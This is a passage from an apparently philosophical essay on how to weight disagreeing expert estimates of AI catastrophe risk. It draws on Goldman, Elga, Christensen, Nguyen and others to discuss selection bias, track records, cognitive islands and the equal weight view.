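When De Cruz surveyed philosophers of religion, 17 of them (12.2%) had gone from religious belief to nonbelief, often as undergraduates who had encountered philosophical objections to theism. Thirteen (9.4%) had gone from atheism or agnosticism to religious belief. The survey probably undercounts people who stopped believing, because some of them will have left for other fields. Philosophical training therefore doesn't seem to have created the theist majority. Selection explains it better, although this doesn't show whether the specialists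 are wrong.

Defenders of the specialists can reasonably reply that selection also shapes the rest of the profession. The essay suggests that undergraduates often find philosophy hostile to religion, so religious students are more likely to drop it. If so, the atheist majority among philosophers in general is partly a result of who stayed, and it isn't a neutral baseline for comparison with the specialists.

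Selection into AI safety is somewhat less worrying than selection into philosophy of religion. Many people acquire a religion from their parents long before they hear a philosophical argument for it, but almost nobody grows up believing in AI catastrophe. Most concerned researchers first encountered the idea as an argument, in a book or online, and found it convincing. Temperament may affect who is persuaded, but being persuaded by an argument is at least a response to reasons. Still, an aggregator who trusts the specialists on AI and the generalists on God, or the reverse, should be able to give a reason other than preferring their answers.

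### Selection and incentives among skeptics

The researchers who stay out of AI safety have selected themselves too. In the example of 1,000 researchers, 10% are convinced by the argument before anyone chooses a career. Of the 932 who don't join the field, 50 are convinced, or about 5.4%. An aggregator who excludes the AI safety field as biased and polls everyone else will therefore find about half the original level of concern.

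Similarly, forecasters who came to think that AI had a good chance of killing everyone might well have stopped forecasting elections and gone to work on AI safety, leaving less worried colleagues behind. People who expect AI to be disastrous also have a strong reason not to build it, so the engineers at AI companies may be less worried than the people who turned those jobs down. People who doubt a danger have little reason to read about it, which may be part of why Field found less concern among experts who knew less about AI safety.

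Financial interests can bias people toward either view of the risk. An engineer with savings in an AI company's shares has reason to hope that its product is safe, and so does an academic whose laboratory depends on the company's grants. The staff of a nonprofit that exists to prevent AI catastrophe have a financial reason to believe that catastrophe is likely. An AI company may gain from talk of danger if it makes the product sound powerful, or lose if it leads to regulation. A safety researcher at such a company may have a salary that depends on the risk seeming serious and shares whose value depends on the risk seeming manageable.

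Defenders of the safety researchers often say that nobody chooses the work to get rich, and that most of the researchers could easily find other jobs in AI. This is a fair answer to the claim that they need the risk to be high to earn a living. It is less convincing as an answer to bias from status and friendship, which are harder to replace than a salary. Skeptics face social pressure as well. A machine-learning professor who predicted human extinction might lose the respect of colleagues who regard the idea as science fiction.

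Arguments from incentives are too easy to make. Climate scientists get more funding if warming is dangerous, and earthquake researchers get more if a large earthquake is due. Someone who dismissed every expert with a professional interest in a danger would dismiss warnings about real dangers along with false alarms.

Even a well-supported explanation of why people believe something doesn't show that they are wrong. A thermometer stuck at 30 degrees is right whenever the temperature happens to be 30, but its reading is no guide to the temperature, so someone who discovers the fault should go back to whatever they knew before looking. Likewise, if concerned researchers would have given high estimates whether or not AI was dangerous, an aggregator should ignore those estimates. Adopting the skeptics' number would still require separate support, and other people could still judge the researchers'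 arguments on their merits.

### What a charge of bias has to show

To correct concerned researchers' estimates for bias, we need to know how large the bias is, because its size determines how much of the disagreement it can explain. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group finished at a median of 20% and the skeptics at 0.12%. If community and career had tripled the odds that concerned participants gave, removing the bias would bring 20% down to about 7.7%. If they had multiplied the odds by ten, the corrected estimate would be about 2.4%, still 20 times the skeptics' estimate. To explain the whole gap, the bias would have to multiply the odds by about 200. In the XPT, a factor of eight would be enough.

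Measuring bias as the distance between people's estimates and an assumed true risk is circular. Comparing people who have ties to effective altruism with people who don't, or people's estimates before and after they join the field, avoids assuming an answer, but the differences may reflect knowledge as well as bias. A better test would change the pressure on people without changing what they know. For example, an organizer could ask researchers for estimates after telling a random half that their answers will be published under their names and the rest that theirs will be anonymous. If safety researchers gave lower numbers anonymously, the difference would measure some of the effect of pressure on them, whatever the true risk is. The same experiment would work on employees of AI companies, whose private estimates might be higher than their public ones. It would miss any bias in what people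 sincerely believe, which is probably most of the bias.

The obvious response to a measured bias is to correct the estimates and leave their weights alone, just as someone whose scale reads two kilograms too heavy subtracts two kilograms. A lower weight makes sense when the size of the bias is unknown, because the estimates are then less informative. Nobody has a good measure of the bias on either side yet, but halving everyone's weight would leave the average unchanged. To change the average by reweighting, an aggregator needs evidence that one group's estimates are less reliable than the other's, and a list of one group's motives isn't evidence of that.

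## Whether a non-expert can identify the experts at all

Some philosophers doubt that an outsider can get good evidence about which experts are more reliable, because recognizing expertise seems to require having it. If they are right, an aggregator who hasn't mastered the subject can't choose well between skeptics and concerned researchers, and one who has will already have an opinion about the risk.

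In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how a wise person could tell a true physician from a pretender. The physician understands only medicine, so questions about anything else won't expose a pretender, and someone ignorant of medicine can't judge the answers to medical questions. Socrates concludes that people can recognize only fellow practitioners of their own art.

The problem of the criterion, which goes back to the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus, is more general. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, we seem to need a method for telling which propositions are true before we can say which ones are, but we can't check the method unless we already know some truths. The same circle arises with experts, because identifying good judges requires a standard that we would need good judges to choose.

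The 20th-century philosopher Roderick Chisholm thought there were only three responses, and that each assumes something it can't support. One is to start from particular cases. An aggregator could assume that Hinton and Bengio are good judges of AI risk and give weight to people like them. Another is to start from a method, such as trusting whoever has a good forecasting record. The third is to give up, but this assumes without argument that we can't start from cases or from a method. Chisholm preferred to start from cases because he thought we do know many things. That may be a reasonable way to begin a theory of knowledge, but it doesn't help much with AI catastrophe, because skeptics and concerned researchers don't agree on any examples of people who judged the risk correctly.

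### What a novice can go on

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how a novice could choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions about the subject that they trust enough to use. A juror who didn't see the crime is in a similar position, but can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have about experts: the arguments they exchange, how many other experts agree with each of them, what third parties think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

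Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use all five, but argues that using them well enough to settle a lasting dispute itself takes expertise. To see how far they help with AI, suppose a skeptic puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 0.1%, a concerned researcher puts it at 20%, and a novice is aggregating their estimates.

The novice can't check most of the two experts' technical statements, but Goldman thinks the course of a debate can still be informative. If one expert has a rebuttal to everything the other says, and the other never manages one, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign of expertise, since some people are just good debaters. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time, unless the experts can debate too. In the AI dispute, the novice may not see a winner.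 The participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial collaboration could give the other side's main arguments as well as their own, so a debate between two of them might well end with both still offering rebuttals.

Third parties can vouch for an expert directly or through credentials. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, because examiners pass people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning therefore shows that other machine-learning researchers think the holder understands machine learning. People on both sides have such doctorates, and the degree doesn't certify anyone's judgment about catastrophes. A fellowship in AI safety comes closer to certifying that judgment, but a skeptic will doubt the people who award it. Levy objects that a novice who relies on third parties faces the same problem again in deciding which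 third parties to trust.

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study that found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports on new cancer drugs but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The effect of funding was visible because the study compared many reports. The aggregator has only one question about AI catastrophe, and both sides have something to gain from their answers. Goldman also warns that novices will have trouble detecting a bias that affects a whole field, which is the kind skeptics allege in AI safety.

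### When more believers mean more evidence

It seems natural to side with whichever expert has more supporters, but Goldman shows that extra supporters can be worth nothing. Suppose an expert, X, believes a claim, H, such as that AI poses a serious danger this century. X's belief is evidence for H if X would be more likely to believe H if it were true than if it were false. If those probabilities are 80% and 40%, learning X's opinion doubles the odds of H. Learning that a second expert, Y, agrees multiplies the odds again, by

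P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. A thousand such followers would add none either. The ratio is also 1 if Y goes along with X only 80% of the time, as long as Y does so equally often whether H is true or false.

Y's opinion adds evidence even if Y is only partly independent of X. Suppose Y would share X's belief 90% of the time when H is true and 60% of the time when it is false. Y's agreement then multiplies the odds of H by 1.5, and since X's belief already doubled them, the two opinions together triple the odds. If Y were fully independent and as reliable as X, Y's agreement would double the odds again, to four times their original value.

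Even if concerned researchers all got their views from the same few books and essays, as a skeptic might say, they could still have judged those views partly independently. Goldman says that someone does this if they hear another person's reasons, think of objections that person never considered, and find good answers to them. Skeptics may also share sources, such as the observation that nothing like this has happened before. To count either group properly, the aggregator would have to know how readily the group's members would have rejected a bad argument.

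Levy thinks it is very hard for an outsider to tell whether researchers are following a crowd or relying on colleagues, as all scientists constantly must. A biologist may rely on evolutionary theory without being an expert in it, and the right amount of trust varies from field to field. So when someone accuses AI safety researchers of groupthink, a novice can't easily tell whether the accusation is true.

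### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2001, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who watches someone get many such predictions right can infer, without learning any astronomy, that this person knows something. Once novices have verified a few experts, those experts can train others or vouch for them.

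Nobody has a track record on AI catastrophes, so the aggregator has to use records of something else. Levy gives the example of ChatGPT. Hardly anyone understands how it works, but anyone can see whether its answers are sensible. Sensible answers are good evidence that its builders know how to build chatbots, but little else may follow from them, as another of Levy's examples shows. If a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the new ones work, you know that the mechanic can replace brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, an engineer who makes an AI system safer may be very good at it and still be wrong about how dangerous the system would otherwise have been.

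Even a good track record on the right kind of question can mislead. Trubody (2015), in *A Paradigm for Your Thoughts*, imagines a non-expert at a 2006 International Monetary Fund seminar where the economist Nouriel Roubini predicted a financial crisis. Another economist, Anirvan Banerji, replied that the leading indexes his institute followed were "not there yet." The institute had predicted American recessions and recoveries in 1990, 2001 and 2002. Roubini had been predicting a recession for some time, but none had come, and most economists disagreed with him. A non-expert who went by track record or majority opinion would have listened to Banerji, but the financial crisis did come.

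Trubody concludes that Goldman's tests work in fields that share a basic theory, such as evolutionary biology, and fail in fields where rival schools disagree about methods. In economics, for example, Roubini relied on historical comparisons and Banerji on economic indicators, and each knew the weaknesses of the other's approach. The AI dispute looks similar, since the two sides also disagree about how much to trust long theoretical arguments.

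I don't think one case, chosen with hindsight, can show that track records are useless in economics, because even a good rule for choosing experts will sometimes choose the wrong one. Banerji was also right in a narrow sense, since the American recession didn't begin until the end of 2007. He had a fair point, too, that anyone who keeps predicting a recession will eventually get one. But Banerji at least had a record of predicting recessions, and people who forecast AI catastrophe have nothing comparable.

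Levy concludes that people use Goldman's evidence to extend trust they already have. Those who trust universities will trust professors, and those who trust AI safety organizations will trust the researchers those organizations support. Both groups are checking credentials, and checking more carefully wouldn't make them agree. Levy compares a novice who tries to settle such a dispute to an "epistemic trespasser," an expert who passes judgment in someone else's field. Levy also points out that disputes tend not to last when a track record is easy to read, so the ones that remain are mostly those that simple tests couldn't settle.

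### Cognitive islands

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen describes the conditions under which only experts can identify experts. A subject is a cognitive island if outsiders can't test expertise in it, either directly or through a related subject. Particle physics isn't an island, because although most of us can't judge a particle physicist's work, nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors and bombs work. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are more likely to be islands.

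The pessimistic view of islands comes from a dispute about moral experts. Cholbi (2007), in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem*, argues that even if moral experts exist, the people who need them can't identify them. A person has to know something about morality to recognize good moral advice, and anyone who knows enough to recognize an expert this way doesn't need one.

Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is either a complete novice or a complete expert, and that people with some understanding can use it to find people with more. For example, a student may notice that an adviser keeps raising arguments which the student couldn't have come up with but which, on reflection, seem better than the student's own. Someone with a blind spot about one kind of moral question may trust a friend on it because the friend has shown good judgment about other kinds. An aggregator might similarly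 trust a researcher on the control of future AI because the researcher has been right about present AI. That works only if people with good judgment about present AI also tend to have good judgment about controlling future AI.

Private trust of this kind doesn't settle disputes between people with different views. The philosopher Sarah McGrath, whose argument Nguyen accepts, says morality has no equivalent of an eye exam to show everyone whose moral judgment is faulty. Without one, a conservative and a liberal can each find advisers they have some reason to trust, but they will choose different ones. Nguyen concludes that an island with serious disagreement can't have a "public license," meaning a way of evaluating experts that everyone accepts. An aggregator forming only a private opinion may manage without a public license, but one who publishes a figure for both skeptics and concerned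 researchers needs something close to it, which a view-neutral criterion would provide.

Choosing advisers by one's own judgment can also magnify a small initial error. Suppose someone thinks it is 60% likely that AI is a serious danger, or odds of 3 to 2. They look for an adviser whose reasoning seems sound and find one who agrees with them. If they count that agreement as independent evidence that doubles the odds, and do the same with four more advisers, they end up at 48 to 1, or about 98%. Someone who starts at 40% and chooses skeptical advisers in the same way ends up at about 2%. By Goldman's rule, none of these advisers should have changed either person's estimate, because both people would have found advisers who agreed with them whether or not AI was dangerous.

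Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. The advisers raise a person's confidence and also teach them what a good argument looks like, and the person then uses that lesson to choose the next adviser. This can happen without the manipulative leaders or lazy audiences that other accounts of echo chambers blame. The same process improves the opinions of people whose judgment was fairly good to begin with, but people on an island have no outside way to check whether they started with good judgment.

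Listening to everyone equally doesn't reliably solve this problem. Nguyen discusses computer simulations by Bert Baumgaertner in which agents listened to everyone, without filtering out those who seemed unreliable. Their beliefs improved only if the more confident agents were also more likely to be right. Otherwise the process favored whichever beliefs agents held most stubbornly.

### Is AI catastrophe a cognitive island?

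The question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe meets Nguyen's first condition, since no outsider can check the answer in time. It doesn't clearly meet the second, because estimates of the risk draw on fields with testable results. People can see whether a machine learning system works, whether security testers can break into a network, and how short-run forecasters score. Nguyen calls a near-island a "cognitive swamp" and suggests high-end finance before the mortgage crash as an example. The question of AI catastrophe seems to be another.

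But the success of machine learning doesn't confirm estimates of AI catastrophe. Reactors depend on particle physics, so they wouldn't work if the physicists were badly wrong. No product depends in this way on an estimate of AI catastrophe. A chatbot answers questions equally well whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%. Risk estimates use findings from machine learning, which is a tested field, but that doesn't mean the estimates themselves have been tested. Trubody discusses the biochemist Michael Behe, who testified for intelligent design, a form of creationism, in a 2005 American court case. Behe was a professor with real training, but the judge ruled that intelligent design was not a scientific theory.

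The links are therefore useful only if skill in the tested fields carries over to the question about catastrophe. Levy argues that judging this also takes expertise, because it requires knowing where one field ends and which skills transfer to the next. During the COVID pandemic, people argued over whether epidemiologists or economists were better placed to advise on lockdowns, and most of the public had no good way to decide. Machine-learning researchers, security specialists and forecasters could all similarly claim authority on AI risk. Experiments can at least partly test whether forecasting skill carries over.

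Skill probably carries over to some parts of the question better than to others. A security specialist with a good record should be able to help estimate how soon AI could break into well-defended networks. Nobody has a record of controlling machines much more intelligent than people, or of predicting how governments would react if they began to lose control. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration agreed closely about how capable AI would be by 2100 but not about how dangerous it would be. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to concern the parts of the question to which skill carries over least.

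### How much an outsider can still do

The best optimistic reply is that the pessimists ask for too much. An aggregator only has to choose somewhat better than chance, not identify the right expert with certainty, and Levy grants that people's ordinary checks filter out some unreliable testimony. Levy also allows that judging between two answers may take less expertise than finding one from scratch, because the judge can build on whatever both sides accept. The two sides of the AI dispute agree on a good deal that a judge could use in this way.

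The arguments are also easier to follow than those of particle physics. An educated reader can understand the claim that the world usually changes slowly, or that other species often did badly when humans arrived. When an argument depends on a technical point, the aggregator can ask people with proven skill in machine learning or security to check that point, without asking them for a probability of catastrophe. Goldman's idea is that verified experts can vouch for other people, but they can also vouch for single claims, on which skeptics and concerned researchers may well agree.

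I find this a convincing answer to the view that outsiders can do nothing. They can exclude people who don't understand the technology, correct technical mistakes and avoid counting copied opinions twice. These checks probably won't help them decide how to weight a well-informed skeptic against a well-informed concerned researcher, since both would pass. And if an educated outsider can judge the main arguments nearly as well as people who have studied them for years, as this reply implies, the aggregator has less reason to defer to those people. But an aggregator who judges the arguments directly relies on their own opinion of the risk, which choosing experts neutrally was supposed to avoid.

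## Judging expertise with the disputed reasoning set aside

An aggregator who already has an opinion about AI risk may still be able to choose experts neutrally by setting aside the reasoning behind that opinion. Philosophers call this bracketing the question. Jurors sometimes have to do the same when they hear a confession but must ignore it and decide based on the rest of the evidence. An aggregator could similarly ask how reliable each person would seem to someone who hadn't yet thought about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

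The philosopher David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls the underlying principle Independence. When you are deciding how far to change your mind because someone disagrees with you, Independence requires you to judge that person's reliability without relying on the reasoning behind your own belief. It is meant to block the circular argument that I am right, so anyone who disagrees with me is wrong, and their disagreement gives me no reason for doubt. Christensen points out that a non-expert could use this argument to dismiss large numbers of experts. An aggregator uses the same argument when giving someone a low weight just because their estimate seems obviously too high or too low.

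Independence still lets you use facts about how people reached their answers. In a later paper, *Formulating Independence*, Christensen imagines two friends working out their shares of a restaurant bill. One is bad at sums with 7s, and today's bill has three 7s. Her friend may trust her answer less for that reason, because the reason doesn't assume that either answer is correct. An aggregator could likewise give less weight to a forecaster who answered in a hurry, whatever the forecast was.

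### The equal weight view

Independence specifies what to leave out, but not how far to change your mind. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, proposes a more exact rule, the equal weight view. When you learn that someone disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the issue through, to being right in such a disagreement. That probability should take into account whatever you have learned about the circumstances. For example, suppose you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you expect her to be the mistaken one in 80% of hot-weather disagreements. If you then disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is the mistaken one.

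The view gets its name from disagreements between epistemic peers. For Elga, a peer is someone you think is as likely as you to be right when the two of you disagree, so your confidence that you are right in such a disagreement should be 50%. The usual definition, which Feldman and Warfield give in *Disagreement* (2010), is that peers share all their evidence and are equally good at interpreting it. If you think a colleague is as clever, honest and well-read as you are, but still expect her to be the one who is wrong when you disagree about politics, she is not your peer about politics in Elga's sense.

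In Elga's rule, "before" refers to the order of reasoning, not to time. You may have made up your mind about an issue years before you met the person who disagrees with you, when you had no opinion of her at all. Elga compares this to knowing the singer Jennifer Lopez both personally and from the tabloids. You can ask what you would think of her if you left out the tabloids, even if you never held that opinion. So an aggregator who has thought about AI risk for a decade can still try to apply the rule.

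The description of the circumstances must be fairly coarse. It can include how much coffee each person drank and how confident each felt. If it included every step of your argument, you would have to work through the argument again to decide who was likely to be right, and so would no longer be bracketing it.

### Why you may not give yourself extra weight

Elga defends the view by asking what would happen if people could favor their own answers. Suppose you and a friend watch a long series of horse races, and you start out thinking you are both equally good at seeing which horse wins. Nobody tells you the official results. Suppose also that whenever you disagree, you are entitled to be 70% confident that you are right. If the races are independent, then after 20 disagreements you would be about 95% confident that you had been right more often than your friend. After 100 you would be practically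 certain. You would conclude that you are the better judge, although you had checked your friend's answers only against your own.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Elga thinks it is absurd even if you are the better judge, because comparing your answers with your friend's gives you no evidence of that. Only a percentage of 50% avoids the problem.

An aggregator can easily bootstrap without noticing. Suppose a skeptical aggregator reads a concerned researcher's answers to 30 questions about the next century, disagrees with 25 of them, and concludes that the researcher has poor judgment about AI. None of the 30 questions has resolved, so the aggregator has only counted disagreements. A concerned aggregator could make the same mistake about a skeptic. The argument doesn't apply to forecasts that have turned out wrong, which provide the outside check that the horse races lacked.

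A long run of disagreements can sometimes be informative. Christensen imagines that 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate and the other 1% are almost always wrong. You know yours came from a good publisher but know nothing about a stranger's. If the errors in different almanacs are independent and every question has a yes-or-no answer, one disagreement should cut your confidence in your almanac's answer from 98% to about 60%. After three disagreements in a row, you should be about 99% sure the stranger has a bad almanac, and you can trust your own again.

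This reasoning respects Independence, because it never assumes that any particular answer is right. But it works only because you had separate grounds for trusting your own almanac, and an aggregator comparing a skeptic with a concerned researcher has no such grounds for trusting either one. The questions also have to be largely unrelated, because two people who differ about how quickly the world can change will disagree about dozens of questions on AI even if both are generally reliable.

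### Ann and Beth

The equal weight view seems to require people to give up most of their controversial opinions, since intelligent and well-informed people disagree about nearly every controversial issue. Elga replies that we rarely count the people who disagree with us as peers on those issues. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions they have discussed, such as whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it. She therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion the same weight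 as her own. Beth can treat Ann's opinion the same way.

With a multiplication problem, Ann could judge Beth's arithmetic from Beth's training and past answers without having any opinion about the answer. But opinions about abortion come in clusters, so if Ann set one aside, she would still hold the related ones.

Elga accepts that the people we count as peers on such issues tend to agree with us already. That suits someone who wants to keep their convictions, but it is a problem for an aggregator. Even if the aggregator followed the rule honestly, the average estimate from a panel of their peers on AI risk would probably be close to their own.

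An obvious objection is that Ann has no right to assume she is correct about souls and rights, since Beth disputes those too, so she should treat the whole cluster as one question and set it all aside. Elga answers that there would then be no fact about what Ann thinks of Beth's reliability, because Ann would have set aside too much of her own outlook to have an opinion. She might still think Beth is good at mathematics, etiquette and film criticism. But whether those skills make someone a good judge of ethics is partly an ethical question, so Ann would have set aside her view on that as well.

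### The questions around AI catastrophe

AI catastrophe is also part of a cluster. From their adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues list four expectations that help to explain the disagreement about it:

- how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI
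- how well society will respond to the danger

The two sides also differed over how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

Suppose a skeptic sets aside only the question of catastrophe. The skeptic still believes that AI will take centuries to displace humans as the main force in the world, and that long theoretical arguments are a poor guide to the future. A concerned researcher expects the displacement within decades and relies on such an argument. The skeptic can therefore follow Independence and still expect the researcher to be wrong about catastrophe, without using any reasoning about catastrophe itself. The researcher can likewise follow Independence and expect the skeptic to be wrong, on the grounds that the skeptic underestimates how fast AI will advance and rejects the only kind of argument that could warn of something unprecedented.

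This kind of bracketing might achieve little. In *Epistemology of Disagreement and the Moral Non-Conformist*, Sherman reads Elga's rule as an average weighted by how likely each person is to be right. The final medians from the collaboration were 0.12% for the skeptics and 20% for the concerned researchers. If each side thinks itself nine times as likely as the other to be right, the skeptic's new estimate is (9 × 0.12% + 20%) / 10, or about 2.1%, and the concerned researcher's is (9 × 20% + 0.12%) / 10, or about 18%. If they had counted each other as peers, both would have ended up at about 10%.

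This formula is only a rough guide. Elga says the equal weight view doesn't generally amount to averaging, and Christensen gives a case where averaging goes wrong. Suppose you are 92% confident of something, after allowing for the chance that you made a mistake, and a peer who assessed the same evidence separately is 91% confident. Averaging would lower your confidence slightly, but you should become more confident, because your peer's answer is a sign that you didn't make a mistake.

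If both sides set aside the whole cluster, they can still judge each other's honesty, education and diligence, but well-informed people on either side may score about equally well on these. They can also check each other's past forecasts of elections and wars, but this raises the same difficulty that Ann has with Beth's mathematics. Whether skill at such forecasts carries over to AI depends partly on whether AI will break with the past, and they have set that question aside too.

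The two sides in the collaboration had more in common than Ann and Beth do, since both expected very capable AI by 2100. Elga says that if Ann and Beth disagreed politically only about abortion and a few closely related issues, Ann might well have to count Beth as a peer or nearly one. Skeptics and concerned researchers fall somewhere between this case and the original one. Each side therefore has some reason to take the other's estimate seriously, but what they share doesn't show which of them is the better judge of the questions they disagree about.

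Christensen suggests setting aside only the disputed steps of reasoning. An aggregator could then give less weight to anyone who denies something both sides accept, such as that AI is likely to become very capable this century. That might remove a few people from the panel, but it wouldn't help much in dividing weight between the two sides, since they agree on those points.

### Estimates that look absurd

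Some estimates seem so extreme that an aggregator may want to discard them without further inquiry. Elga discusses a case like this from Christensen. You and a friend divide the bill for a modest dinner. You get $28 each, and your friend, whose arithmetic is usually as good as yours, gets $280. It would be silly to think the two answers are equally likely to be right.

The equal weight view can explain this. Before doing the sum, you would have expected to be right about half the time when you and your friend disagreed, but much more often when your friend's answer struck you as insane. Your friend's answer does strike you that way, so you may favor your own. You are relying on how often such reactions are correct, not on your calculation.

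Elga then changes the story so that your friend finds your answer just as insane as you find hers. The two of you have had many disagreements like this, and each has had to admit being wrong about half the time. Your sense that her answer is insane now gives you no reason to favor your own, so you should think the two answers equally likely to be right.

Disagreements about AI are more like this second version. Someone who puts the risk at 99% and someone who puts it at 0.1% may each think the other's estimate is insane. There is no record of earlier AI catastrophes to show whose sense of absurdity is more trustworthy, so an aggregator who finds only one of the estimates absurd has taken a side.

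A rule that discounts everyone below 1% or above 99% isn't neutral, though it looks more even-handed. How extreme an estimate seems depends on the assumptions one starts from. Hardly anyone objects when astronomers put the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity this century far below 1%. A skeptic who thinks of AI catastrophe as another unprecedented disaster will regard 0.1% as an ordinary estimate, and perhaps a high one. Someone at 99% may think catastrophe will happen unless people solve several hard problems in time, which makes 99% look ordinary too.

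Great confidence doesn't settle the matter either, although Christensen describes a case in which it nearly does. You work out your share of a bill on paper, check it several times with a calculator, and get $43 every time. Your friend says she did the same and got $45. You may stay confident, because careful checking so rarely goes wrong that the most likely explanations are strange ones, such as one of you being drunk or joking. You can rule these out more easily for yourself than for her. This reasoning doesn't rely on your answer, because you could have done it before seeing the bill. But no method of estimating AI risk is nearly as reliable as repeated arithmetic, and an aggregator comparing two other people doesn't have this inside knowledge of either.

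### When too little is left to judge anyone by

Sherman doesn't think Elga's reply about Ann and Beth justifies either of them in keeping her views unchanged. If Ann can't tell how reliable Beth is, it doesn't follow that Beth is less reliable than Ann. Ann could just as reasonably presume that other people are her peers until she has evidence that they aren't. Sherman also considers another reading of Elga, on which Ann needs some of her values to judge anyone and so can't coherently doubt all of them at once. Even then, Ann should ask what led Beth, but not her, into error. She knows that people can be badly wrong about such things, and if she has no answer, she has no reason to think that she isn't one of them.

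Skeptics and concerned researchers each answer Sherman's question by accusing the other side of bias or ignorance. But neither accusation explains enough of the disagreement to show which side is mistaken.

Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, defends a position closer to Elga's. Independence makes it harder to dismiss opponents, but it also makes it harder to show that they are peers, because people must set aside the disputed reasoning in both cases. The deeper the disagreement, the less they have left to judge by. Vavova compares a friend who disagrees with you only about abortion with Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with you about every moral question. The friend's disagreement should trouble you more, since you have plenty of other grounds for respecting her moral judgment and almost none for respecting Clarisse's.

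Vavova and Sherman are in effect choosing between two rules that Christensen distinguishes. The first is to move toward the other person's view unless you have independent reason to think you are better placed to judge. The second is to move only to the extent that you have good independent reason to think the other person is at least as well placed as you are. Christensen and Vavova prefer the second because the first would lead you to doubt nearly everything. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who says that most people are deluded and that Elvis told him so. If he disputes enough of your beliefs, you have no undisputed grounds for thinking you are saner than he is, and the first rule would require you to move toward his views.

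An aggregator faces a similar choice. Giving everyone full weight unless there is independent evidence against them lets in the man in the foil hat. Giving weight only to people with independent evidence in their favor may leave the panel empty if the dispute is deep enough. Skeptics and concerned researchers are much easier to assess than the man in the foil hat, so either policy would probably admit the well-informed people on both sides, but neither determines how to divide the weight between them.

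In his later paper, Christensen tries to state more precisely what people should set aside. One difficulty is that the relevant evidence often has no clear boundary. Two scientists who disagree about whether volcanoes or a meteor killed the dinosaurs may draw on geology, biology and astronomy, and the evidence on AI risk is at least as scattered. Christensen proposes that people set aside everything their evidence directly shows about the question and treat their own opinion like an instrument reading. For example, if Alicia has taken a drug that makes her wrong 30% of the time on a certain kind of logic problem, even when she feels sure, her confidence in her answer should be about 70%, however compelling her reasoning seems. An aggregator could treat experts' estimates the same way, but would need to know roughly how often they are wrong, and nobody has an error rate for estimates of AI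 catastrophe.

Even this version leaves gaps. In *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, Brauer notes that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean one particular episode of thinking or a general type of reasoning. If it means only the episode, people could work through the same argument again and rely on the second attempt. Christensen uses the example of Isaac, who loathes his country's president and believes the man is a habitual liar, to raise another problem. Isaac knows that his loathing may distort his opinion of the president. It may also distort his opinion of the president's defenders, which is the opinion Independence asks him to use. Christensen isn't sure how to solve this problem. It would affect anyone whose career depends on AI being dangerous, or on its being safe, since setting an argument aside doesn't remove the wish for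 it to be right.

### An aggregator with no settled view

Vavova says that when a disagreement is too deep for people to tell who is reliable, the theory doesn't settle what they should believe, and they have to fall back on whatever else makes their beliefs reasonable. Perhaps they can then keep their earlier beliefs. That may be acceptable for a skeptic or a concerned researcher, but an aggregator with no settled view has no earlier belief to keep and still has to choose how to weight the experts.

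An aggregator who is undecided about catastrophe has no estimate of their own to defend, so they are less likely to mark people down for disagreeing with them. They can also ask colleagues to rate each expert's care and knowledge without seeing the experts' estimates. But someone undecided on that question may still have firm opinions about how fast technology changes or how much weight long arguments deserve. Those opinions can tilt the ratings toward one side, even if no rater has seen an estimate.

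If the aggregator can set those opinions aside too, and nothing that remains favors either side, equal weights are the natural choice. They don't require believing that the two sides are equally reliable. Suppose the aggregator is sure that one side deserves 0.9 of the weight and the other 0.1, but has no idea which is which. Each side's expected weight is then the average of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.5. Equal weights for the two groups give 1.69% on the XPT's extinction question. But the same ignorance could also justify weighting each person equally instead of each group, which gives 1.03%. Bracketing doesn't settle which figure to use, because the choice between weighting groups and weighting people doesn't depend on any reasoning about AI.

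## Treating an expert's opinion as evidence of reliability

Bracketing requires an aggregator to judge experts without using any opinion about AI risk. Some philosophers think this goes too far, because people's beliefs are often good evidence of how well they judge. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives the example of Anna, who sees a distant acquaintance claim on social media that childhood vaccines cause autism. Anna believes that they don't, so it seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less. Most of us would react in much the same way to a professor of medicine who made this claim, and the professor's credentials wouldn't do much to make us doubt the vaccines.

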